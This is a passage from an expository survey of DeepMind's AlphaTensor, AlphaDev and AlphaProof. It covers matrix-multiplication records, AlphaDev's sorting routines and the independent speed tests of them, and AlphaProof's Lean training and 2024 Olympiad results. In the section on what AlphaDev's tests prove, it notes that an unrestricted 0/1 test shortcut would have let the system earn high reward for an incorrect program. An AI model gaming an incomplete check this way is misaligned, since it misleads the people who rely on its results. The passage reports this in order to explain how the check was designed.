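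AlphaTensor did not improve the 4 × 4 record in ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues used a logic solver to prove that they could not convert their 47-multiplication schemes to ordinary arithmetic by turning some of the 1s into −1s. But AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 nonequivalent 4 × 4 schemes with 49 multiplications, while mathematicians had previously known only those built from Strassen's.

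The researchers also report improvements for more than 70 matrix sizes, up to 12 × 12. Most came from a known technique for building large schemes out of small ones, with AlphaTensor's discoveries as parts. For example, they combined an older scheme with one of AlphaTensor's to multiply a 5 × 8 matrix by an 8 × 10 matrix in 287 multiplications instead of 291.

In one case, researchers extended AlphaTensor's results further than the program could. A skew-symmetric matrix is one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. Earlier methods for multiplying such an n × n matrix by a list of n numbers used about n² multiplications. AlphaTensor solved the problem for small n. The researchers spotted a pattern in its solutions and proved that a method with (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many, works for every n.

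Fawzi and colleagues also tried rewarding speed directly. After each game, they ran the resulting scheme on a real chip and added its measured speed to the reward. The task was to multiply 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into 16 blocks. On Google's TPU v2 chip, the best scheme ran 10.3% faster than standard multiplication, compared with 6.6% for two rounds of Strassen. It used the same 49 multiplications as Strassen and more additions, but arranged them so that the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, could merge them efficiently. A scheme tuned for the Google chip did less well on an Nvidia chip, and vice versa. The timings left out loading the matrices and cutting them into blocks, which the researchers argue would take almost no time if programmed carefully.

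### How long the lead lasted

Fawzi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier computational approach could handle the 4 × 4 problem. In the same month, October 2022, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer replied with *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵*, named with the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. The paper gave a 5 × 5 scheme modulo 2 with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's, and a new 4 × 4 scheme with 47.

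Kauers and Moosbauer used no neural network. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (December 2022) explains their method, which starts from any correct scheme and repeatedly makes small changes that keep it correct. Suppose a scheme adds the product xy to output p and the product xz to output q. We can replace xy with x(y + z) and also subtract xz from p. Output p still receives x(y + z) − xz = xy, and q is unchanged. This change, called a flip, gives a different scheme with the same number of multiplications. After many flips, two products may have the same two factors, and the program can then merge them to save a multiplication.

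The flip graph is the network of all schemes, linked by these changes, and the search is a random walk through it. A program can take 100 million steps in minutes and needs almost no memory. Starting from the school method, the walks reached 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2, and Kauers and Moosbauer collected more than 100,000 schemes of that length. None of them converts to ordinary arithmetic. For 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 matrices, the walks reached 60 modulo 2 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic, while AlphaTensor's best schemes used 63 in both.

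AlphaTensor's results remained useful to searches by random walk. For 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, walks from the school method got stuck at 97 multiplications, but a walk from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme reached 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor had reached a part of the space of schemes that the walks had missed, although the walks' way of searching for it was still crude. In 2024 Arai and colleagues reached 94 by starting from the school method for 2 × 2 matrices, finding a good scheme for each size and extending it to the next.

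| Problem | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor, 2022 | Flip graphs, 2022 | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 (2025) |
| 5 × 5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 (2025) |
| 5 × 5, ordinary arithmetic | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 (2025) |

Moosbauer and Poole (2025) hold the 5 × 5 record, set in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*. They searched only schemes with certain symmetries, which Strassen's scheme also has, making the search space much smaller. Their 93-multiplication scheme works in any arithmetic, and they also cut the 6 × 6 count from 160 to 153. Neither scheme beats Strassen's on very large matrices. Applied repeatedly, the 5 × 5 scheme has an exponent of about 2.816, against Strassen's 2.807, and the 6 × 6 scheme would need one fewer multiplication to beat Strassen's.

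AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system built on a language model, broke the 4 × 4 record in ordinary arithmetic with a scheme that uses 48 multiplications and complex numbers. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) reports that other mathematicians then removed the complex numbers but still had to allow the fraction ½. Division by 2 is impossible modulo 2, so the new scheme does not replace AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme there. Kauers and Wood used flip graphs to find better schemes for about 30 matrix sizes, sometimes starting from AlphaEvolve's schemes. Learned systems and random walks have thus been improving on each other's results.

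For 3 × 3 matrices, neither approach has beaten Laderman's 23 multiplications. AlphaTensor also found 23, and more than 95% of Kauers and Moosbauer's walks of ten million steps reached 23, but none reached 22. Researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions instead. *A Rank 23 Algorithm for Multiplying 3 x 3 Matrices* (2026) presented a scheme with 59 additions, and *A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) later reduced this to 52.

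### What the game supplied

TensorGame has an exact simulator that takes almost no compute, since each move is a subtraction. But when the researchers rewarded multiplication schemes for running fast on a chip, the tree search would have had to time a scheme for every line of play it considered. That was too slow, so they trained the network to predict the timings and used its predictions in the search.

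The verifier is as good as any in this field. A scheme is correct if its moves reduce the cube to zero, and the fewer moves a correct scheme takes, the better it is. Measurements of running time are less reliable. When the researchers timed a single scheme repeatedly, its apparent lead over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the chip changes its clock speed. They therefore timed Strassen's method alongside each scheme and repeated the test for the most promising schemes on as many as 17 machines.

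AlphaTensor's game has closed rules, but the designers made them too restrictive in one respect. They had to list the permitted coefficients in advance, and in ordinary arithmetic they allowed only the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Changes of basis let the program reach a few others, but only whole numbers. AlphaTensor therefore could not have found the 48-multiplication scheme, which uses halves as coefficients, however long it trained. Fawzi and colleagues had named the fixed list as a limitation in 2022. Unlike KataGo's weakness, which lay in legal positions it had not explored, this limitation came from the rules themselves.

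TensorGame has no opponent to keep the difficulty at the right level. Random cubes and the mixture of matrix sizes each partly filled that role. A program trained on all sizes up to 5 × 5 found the 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, while one trained only on 4 × 4 matrices got no lower than 49. A fresh program quickly found 47 again when given solutions for two smaller sizes (3 × 3 times 3 × 4, and 3 × 4 times 4 × 4), but not when given only one of them. Arai and colleagues' walks also benefited from working up from smaller sizes, so the benefit does not depend on a neural network.

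The human knowledge built into AlphaTensor includes the symmetries of the problem as well as the game itself. The flip-graph results make it hard to say how much of the success came from learning. Once mathematicians had a compact way to write down schemes and a way to change them that kept them exactly correct without extra checking, a random walk could match AlphaTensor at most small sizes and soon beat it at several. AlphaTensor's results are therefore better evidence that heavy computing can solve a well-posed search problem than that learning from experience is the only or best way to solve it. Strassen and Laderman set their earlier records by hand, but the 5 × 5 record of 98 that AlphaTensor beat came from computer-aided numerical methods.

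## AlphaDev: shorter sorting routines in machine code

AlphaTensor tried to reduce the number of multiplications, which is only a rough guide to how long a program takes to run. AlphaDev builds a program from the individual instructions a processor carries out. Its main task was to find routines that sort three, four or five numbers in fewer instructions, or in less time, than the best human-written ones.

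### Why short sorts matter

A typical sorting function picks one number from the list, moves the smaller numbers to one side and the larger ones to the other, and then does the same to each side. When the pieces are only a few items long, it switches to routines written for short lists. One large sort calls these routines many times. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers call the ones in libc++, a widely used library for the C++ programming language, trillions of times a day.

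Programmers write in languages such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, each of which performs one small operation. A "mov" instruction copies a number from one place to another. A "cmp" instruction compares two numbers and records the result in a flag. A conditional move copies a number only if the flag has a certain value. The processor loads numbers from memory into registers, a few very fast storage slots, before working on them.

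The human benchmark for a short sort is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. Each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Sorting three numbers takes three steps, or 12 instructions, plus six more to load the numbers from memory and store them again, for a total of 18. Sorting four numbers takes five steps and 28 instructions in total, and sorting five takes nine steps and 46 instructions. These routines contain no branches, which are points where the data determines which instructions run next. Processors start work on later instructions before a branch's outcome is determined, and they lose time when they predict it wrongly.

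### AssemblyGame

In AssemblyGame, the player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. After each turn, the game runs the unfinished program on a fixed set of test inputs. The player sees the instructions so far and the resulting values in the registers and memory. The reward depends partly on how the program's outputs compare with the correctly sorted lists and partly on speed, using either a penalty for each instruction or the program's measured running time. The game ends after a limited number of turns, and a program that sorts correctly but slowly still loses.

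Like AlphaZero, AlphaDev combines tree search with a policy and value prediction, but it predicts two values, one for correctness and one for running time. As in AlphaTensor's speed experiment, the search uses the predicted running time instead of timing each program, so the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs that AlphaDev generated. They also ruled out many pointless moves in advance. For example, AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order, could read and write each location only once, and could not make two comparisons in a row. Training used up to 16 processor cores designed for neural networks, while up to 512 copies of AlphaDev played games on separate chips. The longest run took two days.

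### The swap move

AlphaDev's best-known discovery removes one instruction from the routine for sorting three numbers, A, B and C. The sorting network first compares B and C and swaps them if necessary, so that B is at most C. It then compares A with C, and finally compares the smaller of those two with B. The smallest number is min(A, B, C), which equals min(A, B) because B is at most C.

The first step reduces the six possible orderings of 1, 2 and 3 to three, and we can check each of them:

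| Original order | A, B, C after the first step | Smallest: min(A, B) | Middle: max(B, min(A, C)) | Largest: max(A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 or 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The shortcut works only because the first step has already put B and C in order. Without that step, the list 2, 3, 1 would give min(A, B) = 2, although the smallest number is 1.

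Let X be the smaller of A and C. When the last step begins, one register holds X and another holds A. The standard routine copies X over A, compares X with B, and overwrites the copy with B if B is no larger. AlphaDev saves an instruction by leaving out the copy. If B is no larger than X, the routine writes B over A, so the register's old contents don't matter. If X is smaller than B, X must be A, because C is at least B, and the register already holds A.

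*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) explains that a compiler's usual optimizations would not remove the copy, because doing so requires reasoning about minimums and maximums. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compares the swap move to AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sae Dol, since both look like mistakes. The comparison fits in that respect, but the practical value of removing the copy is less clear than that of the Go move, which helped to win a game.

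### Shorter programs and faster programs

Mankowitz and colleagues trained AlphaDev on fixed-length sorts and on variable sorts, which accept any list up to a certain length. They also applied it to VarInt, a routine that unpacks compressed whole numbers.

| Routine | AlphaDev's instructions | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Variable sort, up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
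| Variable sort, up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 63 | 115 |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 |

The largest savings in code length are in the variable sorts. The human benchmark checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for that length. AlphaDev's routine for up to four items sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a simplified routine. When the researchers rewarded measured speed instead of shorter code, the variable sorts ran only about 4%, 5% and 6% faster than the benchmarks. Much of the code saved probably consists of instructions that any single run would have skipped.

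The supplement to the paper shows that a program's length can be a poor guide to its speed. For fixed sorts of three to seven items, Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time. The correlation was about zero for the variable sort of up to four items and −0.68 for the sort of up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. On a problem from a programming competition, AlphaDev's fastest program had 29 instructions and the human solution had 13, but AlphaDev's ran about 12% faster because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

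DeepMind translated the fixed sorts into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the first change to this part of the library in over a decade. The researchers report improvements of up to 70% for lists of five items and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. For five items they used a 43-instruction version because it produced more efficient C++ than the 42-instruction one.

Most of the 70% speed-up probably did not come from AlphaDev's new tricks. On three processor types, its code took 58% to 70% less time to sort four 32-bit integers, and 61% to 71% less to sort five, yet its four-item routine is no shorter than the human benchmark. The old library code had branches and the new code has none, which would explain why both routines gained about equally. Mankowitz and colleagues credit the branch-free code as well as the swap move. Programmers already knew that branch-free code helps. In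 *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had used it for the short lists in a larger sort and measured significant speed-ups.

The gains on long lists also depended on the processor and the type of number. For lists of 262,144 items, sorting ranged from 2.8% faster for 64-bit integers on an AMD chip to 1.2% slower for numbers with decimal fractions on an Intel chip.

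### Independent speed tests

Within days of the paper's publication, the programmer zeux (2023) timed the last two steps of the three-item network with and without the copy that AlphaDev removes. Both versions took the same number of clock cycles on an AMD processor. The likely reason, according to Ullrich and Hack, is that a modern processor can handle a copy between registers by relabelling them, without any calculation. The copy still takes up some of the processor's instruction memory and has to be decoded, so removing it might help a little in some programs.

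A month later, Neri (2023) reported in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* that a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and chip. Recent compilers turn the C++ routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's 17.

Ullrich and Hack compared many routines under the same conditions. On lists of three, a version with branches took 27.7 milliseconds, AlphaDev's routine took 6.7, and an ordinary handwritten C++ version that compiles to branch-free code took 6.6. They also timed all 5,602 shortest possible programs for this task, and the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest. Programs of equal length can therefore differ far more in speed than AlphaDev's routine differs from the human benchmark.

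The differences shrink inside a complete sorting function. When Ullrich and Hack used each routine within quicksort, on lists of up to 20,000 items, quicksort took 787 milliseconds with AlphaDev's routine, 778 with the handwritten one and 829 with the one that uses branches. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that AlphaDev's routines for three to five items gave quicksort negligible gains on random lists. Adding the routines for six to eight items made quicksort up to 1.25 times as fast on lists of 10,000, but the advantage shrank as the lists grew. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, the programmer Justine (2023) found that a simple quicksort ran 7% faster without the short routines.

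AlphaDev helped bring faster code into an important library, and the programs it found are correct and new. But independent tests do not show that it made sorting faster than skilled programmers could. Any advantage over good branch-free code is small and depends on the chip and the surrounding program.

### Was learning necessary?

To test whether AlphaDev's learning mattered, Mankowitz and colleagues compared it with stochastic search. This method makes a random change to a program, such as swapping two instructions, and usually keeps the change if the program then makes fewer errors or becomes shorter. It had at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev. When it started from an empty program, it never found the shortest fixed sorts, and it found no solution at all for the variable sorts. It examined up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev never examined more than 12 million.

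When the stochastic search started from a good human program instead, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed sorts and used less computing. It still lost on the variable sorts. Timing a program after every random change would have taken too long, so the search optimized length, which is a misleading guide to speed for programs with branches. The researchers timed its correct programs only at the end. AlphaDev's learned prediction of running time gave it an advantage on these sorts.

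Ullrich and Hack used a third approach, enumerative search, which works through possible programs systematically. To sort three numbers, it starts with all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 and applies each candidate instruction to all of them. The fewer different arrangements remain, the closer the program is to sorting every ordering. The search drops a program if it has lost one of the numbers or has the same effect as a program already found. In its fastest setting, it also drops any program that leaves more arrangements than the best program one instruction shorter.

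| Routine | AlphaDev | Stochastic search from a good program | Enumerative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Sort 4 | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Sort 5 | about 17.5 hours | about 5.8 hours | 11 minutes |

The first two columns show the times DeepMind reported, because AlphaDev's code is not public and Ullrich and Hack could not rerun it. AlphaDev also ran on many specialized chips, while the enumerative search ran on an ordinary computer, so the difference in total computation is even larger than the difference in time.

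The enumerative search can also prove that no shorter program exists, which AlphaDev cannot do. After two weeks of computing, Ullrich and Hack showed that no routine that sorts four numbers using only copies, comparisons and conditional moves is shorter than the standard one. AlphaDev's routine, which matched the standard one at 28 instructions, was therefore as short as possible with those instructions.

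Ullrich and Hack designed their search for branch-free sorting after AlphaDev had found shorter routines. They also tried several general-purpose methods, including logic solvers, planning programs and an existing stochastic search tool, but none produced a routine for four numbers. AlphaDev used much more computing but required less insight into sorting. As with AlphaTensor, a search that people had tailored to the problem caught up with the learned system, but so far only for the fixed sorts, not for the branching programs where AlphaDev had its clearest lead over stochastic search.

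### What the tests prove

A short sorting routine is easy to check completely. It only compares numbers and moves them around, so its behavior depends only on their order, including ties. For example, it treats 10, 30, 20 as it treats 1, 3, 2. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, four have 75, and five have 541. A routine that passes a test for each order is correct for every possible input.

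Eight items can come in 545,835 orders, which was too many to test after every move. Sorting networks allow a shortcut, because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list of numbers, so eight items need only 256 tests. But Mankowitz and colleagues showed that the shortcut fails for assembly programs in general, which can combine comparisons and conditional moves in ways that a sorting network cannot. They give a program of 26 instructions that sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. If they had used the shortcut without restrictions, AlphaDev could have earned a high reward for an incorrect program that seemed to beat the human benchmark by two instructions. The researchers instead worked out which conditional moves keep the shortcut valid and allowed only those. A variant of AlphaDev then saved three instructions on sorts of six items, two on seven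 and one on eight.

VarInt has no such guarantee. The format stores a number in one or more bytes, each with seven bits of data and a marker bit that shows whether another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 10101100 and 00000010. A program decodes them by removing the markers and joining the seven-bit groups in reverse order, which gives 0000010 0101100, or 300 in binary. AlphaDev found a way to test and clear the marker with a single addition, and its branch-free program ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values. But it earned its correctness reward on 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, while five bytes can hold over 30 billion different values. Decoding depends on the values of the bits, not only their order, so the argument for sorting can't show that a program that passes the 80 tests is correct on all other inputs. Developers face the same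 problem when they use incomplete tests as rewards in general software.

Hashing turns a piece of data into a short code so that a computer can find it quickly. Its verifier differs from the one for sorting because the quality of a hashing routine is a matter of degree, depending on how rarely it gives two pieces of data the same code. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev found a routine that was 30% faster for data of 9 to 16 bytes, and that DeepMind released it in Abseil, another public code library.

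### What AlphaDev had to work with

AlphaDev had an exact simulator for correctness, because running a few instructions on test inputs takes almost no time and always gives the same result. Speed was harder to simulate because other programs on the same machine can disturb a measurement, so the researchers timed each final program on 100 machines and used a figure near the fast end of the results. The learned forecast of speed let the tree search take speed into account, but AlphaDev could judge speed only as accurately as the forecast did.

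The verifier was complete for short sorts, and the reward came after every instruction instead of only at the end of the game.

The rules were closed but, as in AlphaTensor's game, too narrow, because AlphaDev could use only a small part of the processor's instruction set. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that an exhaustive search had proved that no program for sorting three numbers is shorter than 17 instructions. Neri then wrote a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a branch-free 15-instruction program that looks up the right order in a table. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum for the instructions they presume AlphaDev had. They also found an eight-instruction routine (not counting loads and stores) that uses the processor's built-in minimum and maximum operations. It ran about 20% faster than the best conditional-move routine. The company mimicry claims a nine-instruction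 routine in *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*. When Ullrich and Hack timed the short sorts in isolation, mimicry's code was slower than AlphaDev's on three numbers and faster on four. Inside quicksort, both results reversed, but the differences were below 1%.

AlphaDev had no opponent to set the difficulty, so the researchers set it by choosing how many items to sort. Each run began with the same empty program, which was enough for sorting up to five items. For six to eight, the researchers also supplied correct but inefficient programs to guide the search, so their claim that AlphaDev learned from scratch applies only to the shorter sorts. They also replaced the exact lookahead with a learned model, as in MuZero, mainly to make AlphaDev faster.

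Most of the human knowledge in AlphaDev was in the choice of instructions, the pruning rules and the tests. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledge that working instruction by instruction gets harder as programs grow, and by 2023 they were exploring whether AlphaDev could optimize programs directly in languages such as C++.

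## AlphaProof: formal proofs learned from human mathematics and machine checking

AlphaDev's 80 tests on VarInt could not rule out a mistake on some other input. Lean avoids this problem because it checks every step of a proof. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, combines AlphaZero's kind of learning with Lean's checks but, unlike AlphaZero, starts from human mathematics.

### A proof in Lean

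Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean it reads P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The state of a proof lists the hypotheses, which we may assume, and the goals, which we still have to prove. A tactic is a command that changes the state. Four tactics are enough here:

| Tactic | Hypotheses afterwards | Goals afterwards |
|---|---|---|
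| (start) | none | P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro h` | h: P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | h: P ∧ Q | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.right` | h: P ∧ Q | P |
| `exact h.left` | | none |

The first tactic assumes the "if" part and names it h. The second splits the goal into two subgoals, and the last two prove these using the right and left halves of h. Together, the tactics build a single expression containing the whole argument, in this case a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that expression, so a faulty tactic cannot get a false proof accepted. Lean users can mark a gap with the word `sorry` and fill it later, but the proof is unfinished until they do.

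Longer proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have written together. They also use stronger tactics, such as `linarith`, which proves many inequalities in one step.

### Proving as a one-player game

Hubert and colleagues turned this process into a game that, like TensorGame, gives a reward of −1 for each move. When a goal splits into subgoals, only the longest branch counts. The proof above has four tactics but scores −3, because its two subgoals take one tactic each and only one of those counts. The rule favours even splits. If a goal needs ten more tactics, they add −5 to the score when divided five and five, but −9 when divided nine and one.

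AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It takes the proof state as text and produces a policy, which proposes tactics, and a value, which predicts the number of steps left. Because a tactic can be almost any string of characters, there is no list of legal moves, so the network proposes six tactics at a time. Lean runs them, and the search drops those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the network proposes six more tactics. With the published settings, this first happens after about 2,150 visits.

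The search differs from AlphaZero's in two other ways. When a goal splits into subgoals, every subgoal needs a proof, so the search starts with the one that looks hardest, since work on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one fails. AlphaProof also never commits to a step. A chess program has to make a move and then search again from the new position, but AlphaProof has no opponent, so it grows one tree until it finds a proof or its budget runs out.

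### Training, in order

The researchers first pretrained the network with roughly 50 passes through a collection of code and mathematical text from which they had removed all Lean code.

The network then learned to imitate human proofs from Mathlib. Each training example paired a proof state with the tactic that the human author used there. This taught the network to write Lean. It also gave the network its first value estimates, because a finished proof shows how many steps remained at each point.

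The third stage produced practice problems. Mathematics has no single starting position, and working on a theorem about prime numbers leads to subgoals of that theorem, never to an inequality about triangles. The learner therefore needs a large and varied stock of statements to start from. People had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language, so the researchers translated problems into Lean by machine, a process known as autoformalisation.

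The translator was a version of Gemini, Google's language model. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and explained their reasoning in full for about 50. Gemini used those 50 as a guide to write explanations for the others, which gave a training set of about 7,000 examples. The translator was then trained on problems that already had a trusted Lean version. A version of AlphaProof that used less compute tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the trusted one, and adding the successful translations brought the training set to about 70,000 examples. The finished translator often wrote many versions of the same problem, so a million problems produced 80 million statements.

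Many of these statements are incorrect translations. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, Lean experts accepted 60% of the translations. The rate was 81% in algebra, 77% in number theory and only 33% in combinatorics.

A wrong translation does little harm when the problem is used for practice. Suppose the original problem asks for a proof that n + 1 ≤ 2n for every positive whole number n, and the translator leaves out "positive". The new statement is false, because it fails when n is 0, but AlphaProof can still try to disprove it by proving its opposite, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. The reward depends only on the formal statement, so it is accurate even when the translation is wrong. But a bad translation can be too easy to teach anything, or far from the problems the researchers cared about, so the translator's weakness in combinatorics may have left AlphaProof with less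 relevant practice there.

The last stage was RL. A scheduling program called the matchmaker assigned AlphaProof statements, choosing at random whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The matchmaker gave priority to statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. According to the settings in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, statements that AlphaProof always proved had a thousandth of the normal priority, and those it had disproved were never assigned again. The search budget began at 250 simulations and rose by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. AlphaProof's network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs, whereas AlphaZero learned from its losses as well as its wins.

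In each training batch, 10% of the steps came from the human proofs in Mathlib and 90% from AlphaProof's own proofs. Training ran for a million batches of 4,096 steps, so the network saw each human step about 1,400 times on average. AlphaProof kept imitating human proofs while it learned from its own experience, so it is not an example of learning without demonstrations.

RL raised solve rates on test problems far above those of the network that had only imitated people. It also reduced how much search the network needed. After training, the network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more simulations.

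### Practising for a single problem

For problems that even a long search did not solve, Hubert and colleagues used test-time RL, in which AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes variants, guided by 791 examples. Some simplify or generalise the problem, while others propose an intermediate result or an analogy. A separate program creates others through small, systematic changes to the hypotheses and goals. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

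AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on these variants and the original problem, starting from the general network. Some of the variants are likely to be just within the system's reach, so they serve the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in self-play. The mathematician George Pólya similarly advised students who were stuck to find an easier related problem and solve that first. Unlike self-play, this method depends on a language model that can already write related problems.

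The stages used vastly different amounts of computation. A TPU day is one day of computation on a TPU, a Google chip for neural networks.

| Stage | Practice material | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics | outside the published budget |
| Imitating human proofs | 300,000 steps | about 10 TPU days |
| Autoformalisation | 1 million problems, made into 80 million statements | about 100,000 TPU days |
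| Main RL | the 80 million statements | about 80,000 TPU days |
| Test-time RL | variants of one problem | up to 500 TPU days per problem in benchmark tests |

Supplying the tasks thus cost more than learning from them. AlphaZero's designers had that part for nothing.

### Results by computing budget

The researchers tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had written out in Lean: miniF2F, which contains high-school competition problems; formal-imo, which has 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding plane geometry; and 189 problems from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The best earlier systems, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, are language models that write Lean proofs mixed with explanations in ordinary language.

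| System and computing per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with test-time RL, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

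The miniF2F column is only a rough comparison because the researchers corrected faulty statements in that set before using it. The Putnam column is more reliable because they counted the other systems' published proofs on the same problems. The gap in that column is very large.

AlphaProof scored higher on past Olympiad problems when it had more computing. The largest budget, 360,000 times the smallest, raised its score by 25 percentage points. At 500 TPU days each, the 258 problems took about 129,000 TPU days, more than the whole main RL stage. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but 20% of the combinatorics problems.

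One weakness of these tests is that the pretraining text may have included ordinary-language discussions of the old competition problems. The researchers removed formal proofs of the test problems and filtered similar problems out of the practice set, but they could not rule out such discussions. A new competition reduced this risk.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all of AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 Olympiad problems came out. The contest has six problems, each worth seven points, and gives students two sessions of four and a half hours.

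Experts translated the five problems that were not plane geometry into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, after the judges advised that solving the formal problems was the main concern. The experts failed to translate Problem 5 within the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Four of the problems ask for an answer, such as all functions with some property, as well as a proof. AlphaProof can only prove or disprove a given statement, so Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that could also run short programs, first proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong answers for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

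AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the combinatorics problems, 3 and 5. The solved problems included Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Proving the right answers took two to three days of test-time RL for each solved problem.

A different program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked much of the plane geometry needed to state such questions. It combines a language model, which suggests extra points to add to the diagram, with a symbolic engine, which derives consequences by fixed rules. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the contest's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. AlphaGeometry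 2 solved the 2024 problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the four solutions and gave each full points, for a total of 28. That score was at the top of the silver range, and 58 students won gold.

### What mathematicians made of it

Gowers told Google DeepMind that the program's ability to find such a non-obvious construction was "very impressive" and well beyond what he had thought possible. He also objected to the comparison with students, because AlphaProof needed more than 60 hours for some problems. Scientific American quotes him as saying that human competitors would "undoubtedly have scored higher" with that much time per problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, made the same point more lightly in the online thread *IMO results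 from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024). He asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over one problem, and congratulated the team on the advance.

The objection is a fair one to calling the result a "medal", but it matters less to the question of what the program can do at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, dismisses it in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* because engineers can usually make a working method faster. Epoch AI is more concerned about how AlphaProof solved Problem 6. A person would prove a series of general facts about the function in question and build up to the result, whereas AlphaProof applied the given property over and over, in effect working through a long and tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the official marking guide resembles AlphaProof's. Epoch AI suspects that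 this style of reasoning is a dead end for most interesting mathematics, and notes that the two unsolved problems seemed to need some insight into a deeper structure.

Epoch AI attributes AlphaProof's failure in combinatorics to a lack of creativity, because these problems use little background knowledge and often have unusual set-ups. Scientific American suggests that such problems are hard to express in Lean. That difficulty cannot explain everything, because people had already translated the benchmark problems, and AlphaProof still solved only a fifth of the combinatorics ones. But if the translator used in training mistranslated two out of three combinatorics problems, AlphaProof also had fewer good problems to practise on, and the results don't distinguish the effect of this from a lack of creativity.

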